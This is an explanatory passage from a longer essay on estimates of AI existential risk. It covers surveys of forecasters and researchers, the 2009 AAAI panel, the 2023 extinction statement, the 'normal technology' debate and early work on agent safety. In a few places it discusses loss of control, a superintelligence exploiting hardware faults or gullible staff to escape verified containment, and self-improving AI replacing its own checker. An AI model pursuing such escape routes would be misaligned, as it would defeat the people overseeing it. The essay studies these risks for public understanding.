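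When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters to estimate directly the chance that all six premises were true, they said 1 per cent, five times the product of their median estimates for the individual premises. They also gave a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it came, a 6 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, which together imply a 2.4 per cent chance. The later date explains some of the difference, but the same group's views can evidently produce quite different estimates.

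Carlsmith was unsure of his own estimate. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 per cent, and he admitted that his central estimate varied with his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. He also regarded the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that asking whether people will avoid a catastrophe makes the risk look too small. It argues that people would have to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that listing the things that must go right to get there would make safety look improbable instead.

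Another approach uses a range of values at each step instead of a single guess. *Dissolving AI Risk* generated many combinations this way and summarised them with a geometric mean, which gave 1.6 per cent. A reader objected that this kind of average can understate the risk. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world where the risk is 40 per cent or one where it is 0.1 per cent. The geometric mean is 2 per cent, but our chance of disaster is about 20 per cent, because there is a 50 per cent chance that we live in the more dangerous world.

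### Surveys of conference-goers and AI researchers

At its July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, FHI asked participants to guess the chances of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median of 5 per cent for human extinction by superintelligent AI and 19 per cent for extinction from all causes. The median for AI killing at least a billion people was also 5 per cent, whereas the medians for nuclear war were 10 per cent for at least a billion deaths and 1 per cent for extinction. Participants seem to have thought that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone.

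People who attend such a conference are likely to worry more than most, and the AAAI's panel of AI researchers was much more sceptical. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, although they noted that some might have meant zero. Leaving out zeros can raise the median a lot. If seven people answer 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent, the median is 5. If four others left the question blank because they thought the risk was zero, the true median is 2.

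Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, who expected superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI. A much larger series of surveys began in 2016. For its 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them took part. Each was asked one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

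| Cause in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Researchers asked about losing control of AI gave higher probabilities of ruin than those asked about AI advances in general, even though ruin through loss of control can't be more likely than ruin from AI advances of any kind. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the most likely reason is the wording, which perhaps brought a particular disaster to mind. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. In the combined forecast, machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not have an even chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116.

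The means are about two to three times the medians because some researchers gave very high answers. If five people answer 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55 per cent, the median is 5 and the mean is 16.2, the same as in the first row. The median is the middle person's answer. The mean is more appropriate for someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right, but a few extreme answers can change it a lot. Journalists can therefore use the same survey to report that AI researchers think there is a 5 per cent chance or a 16 per cent chance.

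Only 15 per cent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's defence of the survey, says that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that researchers already preoccupied with AI risk didn't produce the result, though it doesn't show what the other 85 per cent think.

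Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Critics of the movement say its interest in speculative disasters distracts from present harms such as discrimination. They may be right about priorities, but that wouldn't show that the researchers' answers were wrong.

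A more basic worry is that people don't mean much by "5 per cent". In another study, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning. AI Impacts replies that anyone with a tiny probability in mind would enter 0 or 1 per cent, and that many researchers gave answers well above 5. That seems right for experts, but a group's estimate should not depend so heavily on which examples its members have just seen.

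Selection can also push answers up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how a Harvard audience answered a question adapted from the researchers' survey. Before the event, the mean was 50.5 per cent and the median was in the 40 to 60 per cent band. The wording differed slightly, the audience chose from bands rather than typing a number, and AI had advanced since the researchers' survey. Still, much of the gap between the two groups probably comes from who chooses to attend an event about AI and extinction.

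### Do good forecasters know better?

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, so the Forecasting Research Institute compared 89 experts with 80 superforecasters in a 2022 tournament. According to a summary co-written by Hadshar, the experts' median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 2.13 per cent.

Some of the short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6 per cent.

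Over all 38 questions with known answers, which covered subjects such as climate technology as well as AI, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Participants who did better on those questions were neither more nor less worried about the long term, so the results don't show that the experts are right about catastrophe. A forecaster can also underestimate how fast AI will improve without underestimating the danger. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises already expected advanced systems to arrive, and they gave catastrophe a low total probability because they were confident in how people would respond.

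One participant in the tournament recalled that their group hardly argued at all. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI and had them examine each other's reasons. At the end, the two sides' estimates were still about 20 percentage points apart.

The newest estimates come from a standing panel of experts from industry, universities and policy, which had 339 members when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. In 2030, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario,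 but can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent, and attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Experts think smaller AI disasters are much more likely, giving a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70 per cent.

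To turn the table into a single probability, we would need to know how likely each scenario is. Experts predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the world in 2030. The panel's first report misread its own question and seemed to say that rapid progress had a 23 per cent chance; *Introducing LEAP* describes the correction. Someone could be certain both that 23 per cent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and that most will not, so the figure can't serve as the missing probability.

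### Individual estimates

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's personal estimates, which range from below 0.01 per cent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9 per cent for Roman Yampolskiy, with Karnofsky at 50 per cent. People call such a figure a "p(doom)", but they don't all mean the same thing by doom. For example, the list puts the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46 per cent. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, shows that this was his probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave a 20 per cent probability that most people would die in that period.

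In 2011, Tallinn gave double-digit probabilities for both "us dying from an AGI disaster" and a hard takeoff this century. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who is looking for any cure. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call that Karnofsky and Tallinn recorded, thought SIAI's ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, has given a similar figure of 10 to 25 per cent, but for a different danger. As quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), his estimate is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and it includes harm done by people and governments using AI.

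The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged current models to be low-risk. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said in 2023 that his estimate had risen from about 20 per cent to above 80 per cent in two years.

*If Anyone Builds It* objects to giving a single probability because it hides what people assume others will do. One person may say 80 per cent because she thinks nothing can prevent a catastrophe, and another because he thinks governments could prevent it but won't. Only the second has a reason to campaign for new laws. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was asked for the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI. He said it might be 5 per cent or 50, and that he didn't think anybody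 had a good estimate.

### Using such rough numbers

Rough figures are good enough for some decisions. If a one in 500 chance of extinction this century would justify paying some researchers to study the problem, that decision is the same whether the true figure is 0.2, 5 or 50 per cent. The estimates from most groups surveyed since 2008 would justify the research on that basis. The estimate from Nielsen's sceptic might not, because one in 500 was the figure for a transformed world, and extinction would be less likely still. Someone who wants to dismiss the subject has to explain why the probability is far below almost all of these estimates. Pointing out that the estimates are unreliable isn't enough, since they could be too low as well as too high.

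These estimates are much less useful for ranking one risk above another. In the 2008 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent for both AI and nanotechnology weapons, 4 per cent for all wars and 2 per cent for the worst engineered pandemic. Among AI researchers in 2023, changing a few words in a question doubled the median, so a donor can't tell from a gap between 5 and 2 per cent which problem is worse. If she multiplies either figure by the world's population to estimate the expected lives saved per dollar, the result will be just as uncertain as the original guess.

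## Why most AI researchers were not alarmed, and what their opinion was worth

Some of the best-known people in AI considered the danger of unfriendly AI and were not worried. Fourteen years later, the median AI researcher in a survey gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or similar ruin. The earlier view is part of the answer to XiXiDu's question on Less Wrong about why so few experts seemed alarmed, but it is less clear how much it should have reassured anyone.

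### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. It asked them to address "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about AI, and named Good's intelligence explosion as one source of them.

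Before the panel finished, Horvitz said in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that computer scientists would have had to make a statement eventually, given "the rising voice of the technorati". He also compared the appeal of technologists' ideas to that of the Rapture, the Christian belief that believers will rise to heaven at the end of the world.

After several months of email and phone calls, 19 of the panel's members met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, after halting some of their own experiments, but AI researchers felt no such urgency. Horvitz and Selman wrote in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), that AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

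The panel had three subgroups:

- David McAllester's group considered the pace of AI and the fear of losing control of it.
- Milind Tambe's group looked at shorter-term problems, such as privacy, handing control between people and machines, and criminals or hostile governments using AI in malware.
- David Waltz's group took ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and how people will respond to machines that seem to have feelings.

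The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. It still saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, to help judge how likely each one was. This is slightly at odds with the panel's confidence, since it is hard to be sure that something is unlikely before defining it.

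McAllester's group also suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". Horvitz and Selman's report doesn't include that rationale. It has no argument about how quickly returns on intelligence might diminish, no discussion of what goals an advanced AI would have, and no probabilities. A final report might have included them, but it had not appeared when a book on the singularity reprinted the interim one as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

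The New York Times reported that those at Asilomar generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously on the internet. Their first doubt resembles Hanson's objection to a single AI getting far ahead of the rest, but the second didn't affect SIAI's argument, which didn't depend on intelligence arising that way. The researchers worried more about criminals using speech synthesis to impersonate people, which was a good prediction. Mitchell arrived thinking that Ray Kurzweil, the best-known prophet of the singularity, was far off in his predictions, and left wanting to speak out about the collection of personal data.

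### What the scepticism was worth

The case for trusting the panel is that its members built AI systems and knew how little those systems could do. A newspaper reader in 2009 might have been alarmed by a robot that could open doors and plug itself in, but a roboticist knew how much of the world it couldn't handle. This was the right knowledge for judging whether anything dangerous would happen in the next few years, and on that question the panel was right.

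SIAI was asking about a machine that nobody had designed, and detailed knowledge of current methods is much less useful for that. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher whose comment appears with the 2012 reprint, thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He argued that people who haven't seen a breakthrough can only think about AI in the narrow form they know. He warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He also mentioned one promising niche, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and is now the basis of nearly all advanced AI.

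It's also unclear how closely the panel studied the question. Its members reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but one subgroup had to cover the subject along with robot behaviour rules and popular fears, and most of its members had other research to do. In his longer reply to XiXiDu in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, Yudkowsky said scientists have little reason to read and review very long arguments, because they gain no prestige from it. That is a fair explanation of their silence, but it would apply equally if the argument were bad.

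Researchers also had an interest in finding their work safe, because their field depended on grants and public goodwill. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before opposition hardened, as it had with genetically modified food. Some years later Horvitz was still asking whether premature anxiety might slow or stop important AI research. Such concerns made a reassuring statement likely whether or not it was justified, but they do not show that the panel was wrong. SIAI had an interest too, because it raised money from people who were alarmed.

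### Yudkowsky, Sinick and the appeal to better reasoning

XiXiDu wanted a way to judge the argument without having to settle it personally. If somebody claimed that a particle collider might destroy the universe, XiXiDu would not be satisfied with "I have a bunch of good arguments" and would ask experts who had no connection with that person.

Yudkowsky replied that the experts weren't reasoning well enough for their disagreement to count. "Good reasoning is very rare," he wrote in the thread under *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, and a single mistake can ruin it. He also pointed to pluralistic ignorance, in which each person in a group takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. He said XiXiDu could check the quality of Less Wrong's reasoning by reading his essays on quantum mechanics, which argue that the many-worlds interpretation is clearly correct. Yudkowsky expected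 that XiXiDu would then stop thinking his clever friends disagreed because they knew something he didn't.

This was a poor choice of test. Physicists disagree about many-worlds, so a reader who can't judge between SIAI and AI researchers would have to judge between Yudkowsky and some of the physicists. One commenter found the essays convincing but still wouldn't call a contrarian view of physics obviously right after hearing only one side, from a non-physicist. To show that he reasoned better than experts, Yudkowsky needed cases where he had disagreed with them and later turned out to be right.

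Jonah Sinick, who posted on Less Wrong as multifoliaterose, took Yudkowsky to be saying that people should believe SIAI because its members were very clever. As a counterexample he gave Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, whose ideas about how to save the human species Sinick thought were badly misguided. He argued that if brilliance at geometry didn't make Grothendieck reliable on human survival, skill at interpreting quantum mechanics didn't make Yudkowsky reliable on it either, and that Grothendieck had achieved far more by Yudkowsky's age.

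Some readers objected that Yudkowsky claimed to be more rational than other people, which is different from being cleverer. A brilliant man who goes wrong outside his own subject is, if anything, an example of what Yudkowsky was complaining about. They had a point, but it doesn't help outsiders, who will find unusual rationality much harder to check than intelligence, which at least shows up in theorems and inventions. Sinick's example also counts against the AAAI panel wherever its members went beyond what they knew from building AI. Sinick concluded that people should argue about existential risk from evidence rather than authority.

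SIAI told GiveWell in February 2011 that Jaan Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good intellectual rebuttal to its ideas. He found none and became a donor. This is better evidence than an endorsement by someone who had never looked for objections, but it has the same weakness as the panel's scepticism. If almost nobody has worked on a rebuttal, a few days of asking won't turn one up, however weak the argument is. Karnofsky told SIAI in the same interview that he too had seen few knockdown answers to its arguments, and that this might be because the people best placed to answer were more or less ignoring it. He said the famous ones mostly did, while the well-placed people he knew personally tended to disagree with SIAI on the same grounds as he did.

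### When machines began to see and hear

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after Asilomar, Selman said the panel had thought AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside the field and seemed alarmist. By the time he wrote the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

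The main reason he gave was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for planning, reasoning and search on the assumption that some other system would supply information about the machine's surroundings, but no system could. Selman said that even Stanley, the self-driving car that Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind". Once machines could see and hear, researchers could connect the older methods to the real world.

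Selman acknowledged that the field hadn't predicted this. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and many researchers had given up on them. He still listed common sense as an important unknown, using the example of a ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". People see at once that "it" refers to the table, and today's language models also interpret the sentence correctly.

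The panel members' comfort seems to have depended heavily on AI improving slowly, and many of them became less comfortable when it didn't. Working perception is evidence that AGI might come sooner, but it is very weak evidence about whether an AGI would have bad goals. Researchers who changed their minds for Selman's reason had therefore moved towards only part of SIAI's argument.

Horvitz moved more cautiously. He launched a long-running programme at Stanford that grew out of the panel, and *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) listed loss of control among its topics. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what could make them less likely. In 2009 the advice had been to tell the public that such outcomes were improbable. He still expected the harm from delays in using AI, for instance in hospitals, to outweigh the concerns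 some people had voiced.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 initial signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also names Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The third Turing winner, Yann LeCun, did not sign, and neither did the leaders of Meta, where he worked, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* and the press release.

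At least six members of the AAAI panel signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*: Horvitz, Selman, McAllester, Sheila McIlraith, Alan Mackworth and Michael Wellman. They include both chairs and the head of the subgroup that had recommended telling people not to worry. We can't infer much about the other 19, who may have disagreed or may never have seen the statement.

One purpose of the statement was to make it common knowledge how many experts took the danger seriously. If pluralistic ignorance was keeping people quiet, as Yudkowsky had suggested, this was a sensible remedy. But the statement is a single sentence, so short that a researcher who puts the risk at 1 per cent could sign it alongside one who puts it at 90. It commits signatories to the possibility claim and to doing much more about the risk, but not to the default claim. It does not commit them to the priority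 claim either, because it puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, not ahead of them.

Leading researchers still disagree about the risk. In October 2026 Bengio advised safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies, while LeCun's published estimate of the risk remains far below 1 per cent. Evan Hubinger and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, both signatories in 2023, now publicly discuss extinction and runaway self-improvement as problems for their own employer, whereas in 2009 most people who raised such concerns were outside the field.

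### AI as a normal technology

Today's sceptics have a much fuller argument than the one the AAAI panel published. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor was a doctoral candidate there. They use "normal technology" to describe AI now, to predict its foreseeable future, and to recommend how to treat it.

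They begin with how quickly AI can spread. An invention has to become a useful product, and then people have to adopt the product and change how they work. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan uses programming as an example: the language model is the invention, the AI code editor is the product, and early adopters use it to make simple apps for themselves. Test scores measure only the first stage. Electric power took about forty years to raise productivity measurably, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production around it. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, nobody can speed up this kind of change just by buying more chips.

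Narayanan and Kapoor separate an AI's capability from its power, whereas the usual story of people losing control assumes that one leads to the other. They argue that an AI has only the power people let it acquire, so people can limit its permissions, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, even if its goals are flawed. They answer the paperclip maximiser by arguing that a business wouldn't trust an AI with important decisions until it had done well at less important ones. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at those long before it controlled a factory.

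They therefore advise governments to reduce their uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient, which would help whatever turns out to be true. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse if AI is a normal technology. For example, confining powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They also doubt that anyone can usefully regulate AGI this early. People at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have prepared for an industrial world in general terms, but couldn't have foreseen electricity or computers.

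I find the argument about speed convincing for most of the economy. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, says the argument's proponents are probably closer to right than wrong about whether work will be unrecognisable by 2035. The argument is much weaker for AI research itself. Anthropic doesn't have to rebuild a factory or persuade a cautious hospital before its own engineers can use a new model. If AI speeds up AI research inside a few companies, as METR found at Anthropic, a very capable system could exist while most offices are still working out how to use the previous one.

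Governments might also deliberately remove the obstacles to adopting AI. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, points to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China set up special economic zones to speed up adoption. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, disputes nearly every step of the case for treating AI as a normal technology. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has speed limits, and that people can rely on control without giving AI the right goals.

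The record on control so far partly supports both sides. The evaluators who mistakenly connected Claude to the internet didn't know what permissions it had, so they couldn't limit them. But nothing catastrophic happened, and Anthropic restricted access afterwards, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Their argument depends on people continuing to impose such restrictions as the systems get better at getting around them. It gives good reasons to doubt the default claim, but it doesn't rule out the possibility claim.

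### When should an outsider follow the experts?

Very few donors can work through all this alone, so Sinick's advice to set authority aside isn't really practical. A better approach is to ask how much the experts' statements would have changed if the truth had been different.

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some danger is real. Suppose also that experts who have studied such dangers closely dismiss 90 per cent of the unreal ones and 10 per cent of the real ones. If they dismiss this one, her estimate should fall to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10 per cent. But if the experts have barely looked, and would dismiss 70 per cent of real dangers as well as 90 per cent of unreal ones, her estimate should fall only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or about 44 per cent. Hearing the same from 25 such experts shouldn't lower it much further, because they share the same training and are likely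 to make the same mistake.

An outsider can't observe those percentages, but she can look for signs of them. In the collider case, for example, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider produces have struck the Earth for billions of years, and other physicists could check the reasoning. The AAAI panel promised a rationale and didn't publish one. It also had no record of successful long-range forecasts, and its field didn't foresee the rise of deep learning soon afterwards. In 2009 its opinion was good evidence about what AI could do then and for a few years afterwards, but it should have changed an outsider's mind only slightly about whether an intelligence explosion would ever happen.

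The 2023 statement is a single sentence and contains no reasoning either, and some of its signatories run companies that benefit when people think their products are immensely powerful. But the signatories also had reason to keep quiet, since a warning about extinction invites regulation, and the former panellists were departing from what they had published. That they signed anyway makes it unreasonable to dismiss the subject as science fiction, but it doesn't establish that catastrophe is likely, because other researchers with much the same knowledge disagree.

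Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all understand neural networks about as well as anyone alive, yet they disagree about the risk, so that knowledge probably isn't enough to settle the question. Much of the remaining dispute concerns how fast organisations adopt technology, whether companies will restrain their own systems, and how much power people will hand over. An economic historian or a security engineer may have more relevant experience on those questions than someone who invented a learning algorithm. Nobody has experience of controlling a machine more intelligent than people, so on that point an outsider has to judge the arguments rather than rely on anyone's experience.

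## Who worked on the risk inside AI research

Nobody has controlled a machine more intelligent than people. In 2010, either a fair number of people in AI research or almost nobody was trying to work out how, depending on whom you count. Many computer scientists were making software more reliable, some were giving machines simple moral rules, and a few hoped to build an AGI and worried about the result.

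### Four tests of serious work

An outsider can apply four tests without first deciding who is right about the danger:

1. The work concerns losing control of highly capable systems, not just ordinary errors or misuse.
2. Somebody pays people to do it.
3. It produces results that others can check, such as proofs, experiments or programs.
4. The people doing it answer their critics.

Work can pass all four tests and still not be good, since a proof can be correct but useless. Payment is a crude sign, but few people can keep up difficult research for years in their spare time.

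The number of people counted as working on AI safety at a single company can vary greatly depending on who is included. The website AI Watch, developed by Issa Rice, listed 363 people at OpenAI in June 2024, because it tracks people at organisations connected with AI safety whatever their job. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which tried to count only technical safety researchers, gave OpenAI 15 in September 2025. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, put the number working on safety at about 200, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). Kolter included the teams that build guardrails, run evaluations, investigate problems and write the rules for how models should behave, as well as the team that tries to align models with human values.

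OpenAI's growth can't explain these differences, because the largest figure is the oldest. The guardrail teams belong in the count if the concern is whether ChatGPT will help a criminal, but unfriendly AI calls for a stricter count. The figure of 15 may be too low, since it is an outsider's estimate, and a strict count will also miss research that had another purpose but turned out to help.

### Agents that clean up after themselves

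Some of the earliest technical work on safe agents started from Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to define harm in terms a program could use, and how an agent could avoid causing it without an impossible amount of computation. They also asked what an agent should do when its goals conflicted with avoiding harm, and when it should stop a person from harming herself. They answered only some of these questions in technical detail, because they mainly wanted to persuade colleagues that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe.

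The technical part concerned "softbots", programs that carry out a user's instructions on a computer. A softbot told to free up disk space might delete files that the user can't replace. Weld and Etzioni let the user guard against such harm with two kinds of instruction. "Dont-disturb" ruled out any plan that would upset a given condition, while "restore" let the softbot upset it provided it put things back afterwards. The planning program then searched only for plans that obeyed both.

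This worked when the things to protect were known and listed. It would not work for a system more capable than its makers, which could find ways of doing harm that they had not thought to rule out. The planner also had to predict the effects of its actions correctly, which is much easier with files than with people.

At least two later papers responded to the call. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) addressed the problem for agents that work in teams with people. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon, who later published as Diana Spears, asked what happens when an agent keeps learning after it has been checked. Her agents follow a plan made of a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. The designers verify that the plan has certain properties, the agent changes the plan as it learns, and a program then verifies it again. If the new plan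 breaks a property, the agent repairs the plan.

Checking a group of agents quickly was difficult because the time needed grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with ten states each, for example, have ten billion possible combinations of states. Gordon proved that some kinds of learning can never break some kinds of property, which makes rechecking unnecessary in those cases, and she found faster ways to recheck the rest.

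Of all the early work, this came closest to Yudkowsky's question of how an AI could rewrite itself without losing its good behaviour. But Gordon's plans were small enough to check completely, and the checking program stayed the same while the plan changed. A self-improving AI might replace the checker too. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark explain in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a powerful formal system can't simply prove that another system which reasons in much the same way is reliable, so an AI would need a less obvious method to guarantee that its successor is reliable.

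### What a proof about software can promise

Software verification was a much larger field with very different customers. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a mathematical proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as specified. The proof was important because a flaw in that core can undermine every program that runs on it.

Russell and colleagues say the general form of such a result for an agent is that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified agent can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ is the wrong requirement. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible can do so by repeatedly emptying its dirt container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. A proof that the robot meets this requirement wouldn't show that the designers should have required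 a clean floor instead.

Proofs don't automatically weaken when a system becomes more intelligent. If somebody has proved that a program running on seL4 can't read a certain part of memory, a superintelligence running as that program can't read it through cleverness alone. It would have to find somewhere that the proof's assumptions fail, perhaps a fault in the hardware or a gullible employee, and it would be better at finding such a failure than its makers were. Verified software could therefore help contain an AI, though it wouldn't change the AI's goals.

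Learning makes the problem harder because designers don't know in advance what a system will learn. Russell and colleagues report that the available statistical guarantees mostly cover unrealistically simple settings and still require impractically large samples.

### Machines with morals

Machine ethics, the study of how to make a computer behave ethically, was the field most likely to attract a reader worried about AI's goals. The philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen brought much of the work together in *Moral Machines* (2009). They compared building in ethical rules from the start with letting a machine learn from experience, and favoured some combination of the two. They also considered whether a machine, such as a self-driving car, could apply an ethical theory quickly enough for it to be useful.

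Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built working examples. They gave a program a small number of medical cases and ethicists' judgements about them. The program inferred from these that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the decision isn't fully autonomous and would lead to either any harm or a serious loss of benefit. The Andersons used the same approach for a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine and decides when to tell a doctor that a patient has refused.

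This is a neat solution for a machine with three or four possible actions. The Andersons chose which features of a case mattered, and ethicists agreed about the answers. A more capable system would face choices that no ethicist had considered, and the old rule might not give good answers to them. If the system could change its own program, it would also need a reason to keep following the rule. Wallach and Allen's worry about computing time, however, becomes less serious as machines improve.

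Most writers on robot ethics weren't trying to solve the problem for superhuman machines. *Beyond Asimov* proposes alternative laws based on what humans and robots can realistically do together in the foreseeable future. That focus was sensible for people who had to decide whether a hospital could use a robot next year, but it left the question of an intelligence explosion to others.

### Two literatures about the same machines

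The people who took up that question had little contact with machine ethics. Yudkowsky's 2001 book-length proposal, *Creating Friendly AI*, covered self-improvement, hard takeoff and AIs that tamper with their own goals, which the machine ethics literature largely ignored. But he invented his own vocabulary and cited hardly any earlier research, although Weld and Etzioni's paper and Gordon's were both available. In January 2006 he still wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the topic to cite.

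The neglect was mutual. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, remarked that nobody from machine ethics had attended the meeting at Asilomar. But at least three of the 25 members they list for the sceptical panel, Etzioni, Spears and Tambe, had written papers inspired by Asimov's First Law.

Machine ethicists published in academic journals, where referees expected them to discuss systems that existed or soon would, while Yudkowsky published mainly online, for readers already interested in superintelligence. University researchers who wanted to take up his subject risked looking unserious, and his private terminology made the move harder.

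A commenter in a 2010 Less Wrong discussion of existential risks suggested that people mostly work on the rare, extreme form of a danger because a milder form already worries them. On this view, research on defences against engineered diseases exists because an outbreak could kill many people, rather than because a rarer one might kill everybody, and campaigners against nuclear weapons think mainly of the casualties of an ordinary nuclear war. The commenter thought machine ethics was the beginning of a similar effort for AI, and that military drones such as the Predator had spurred it.

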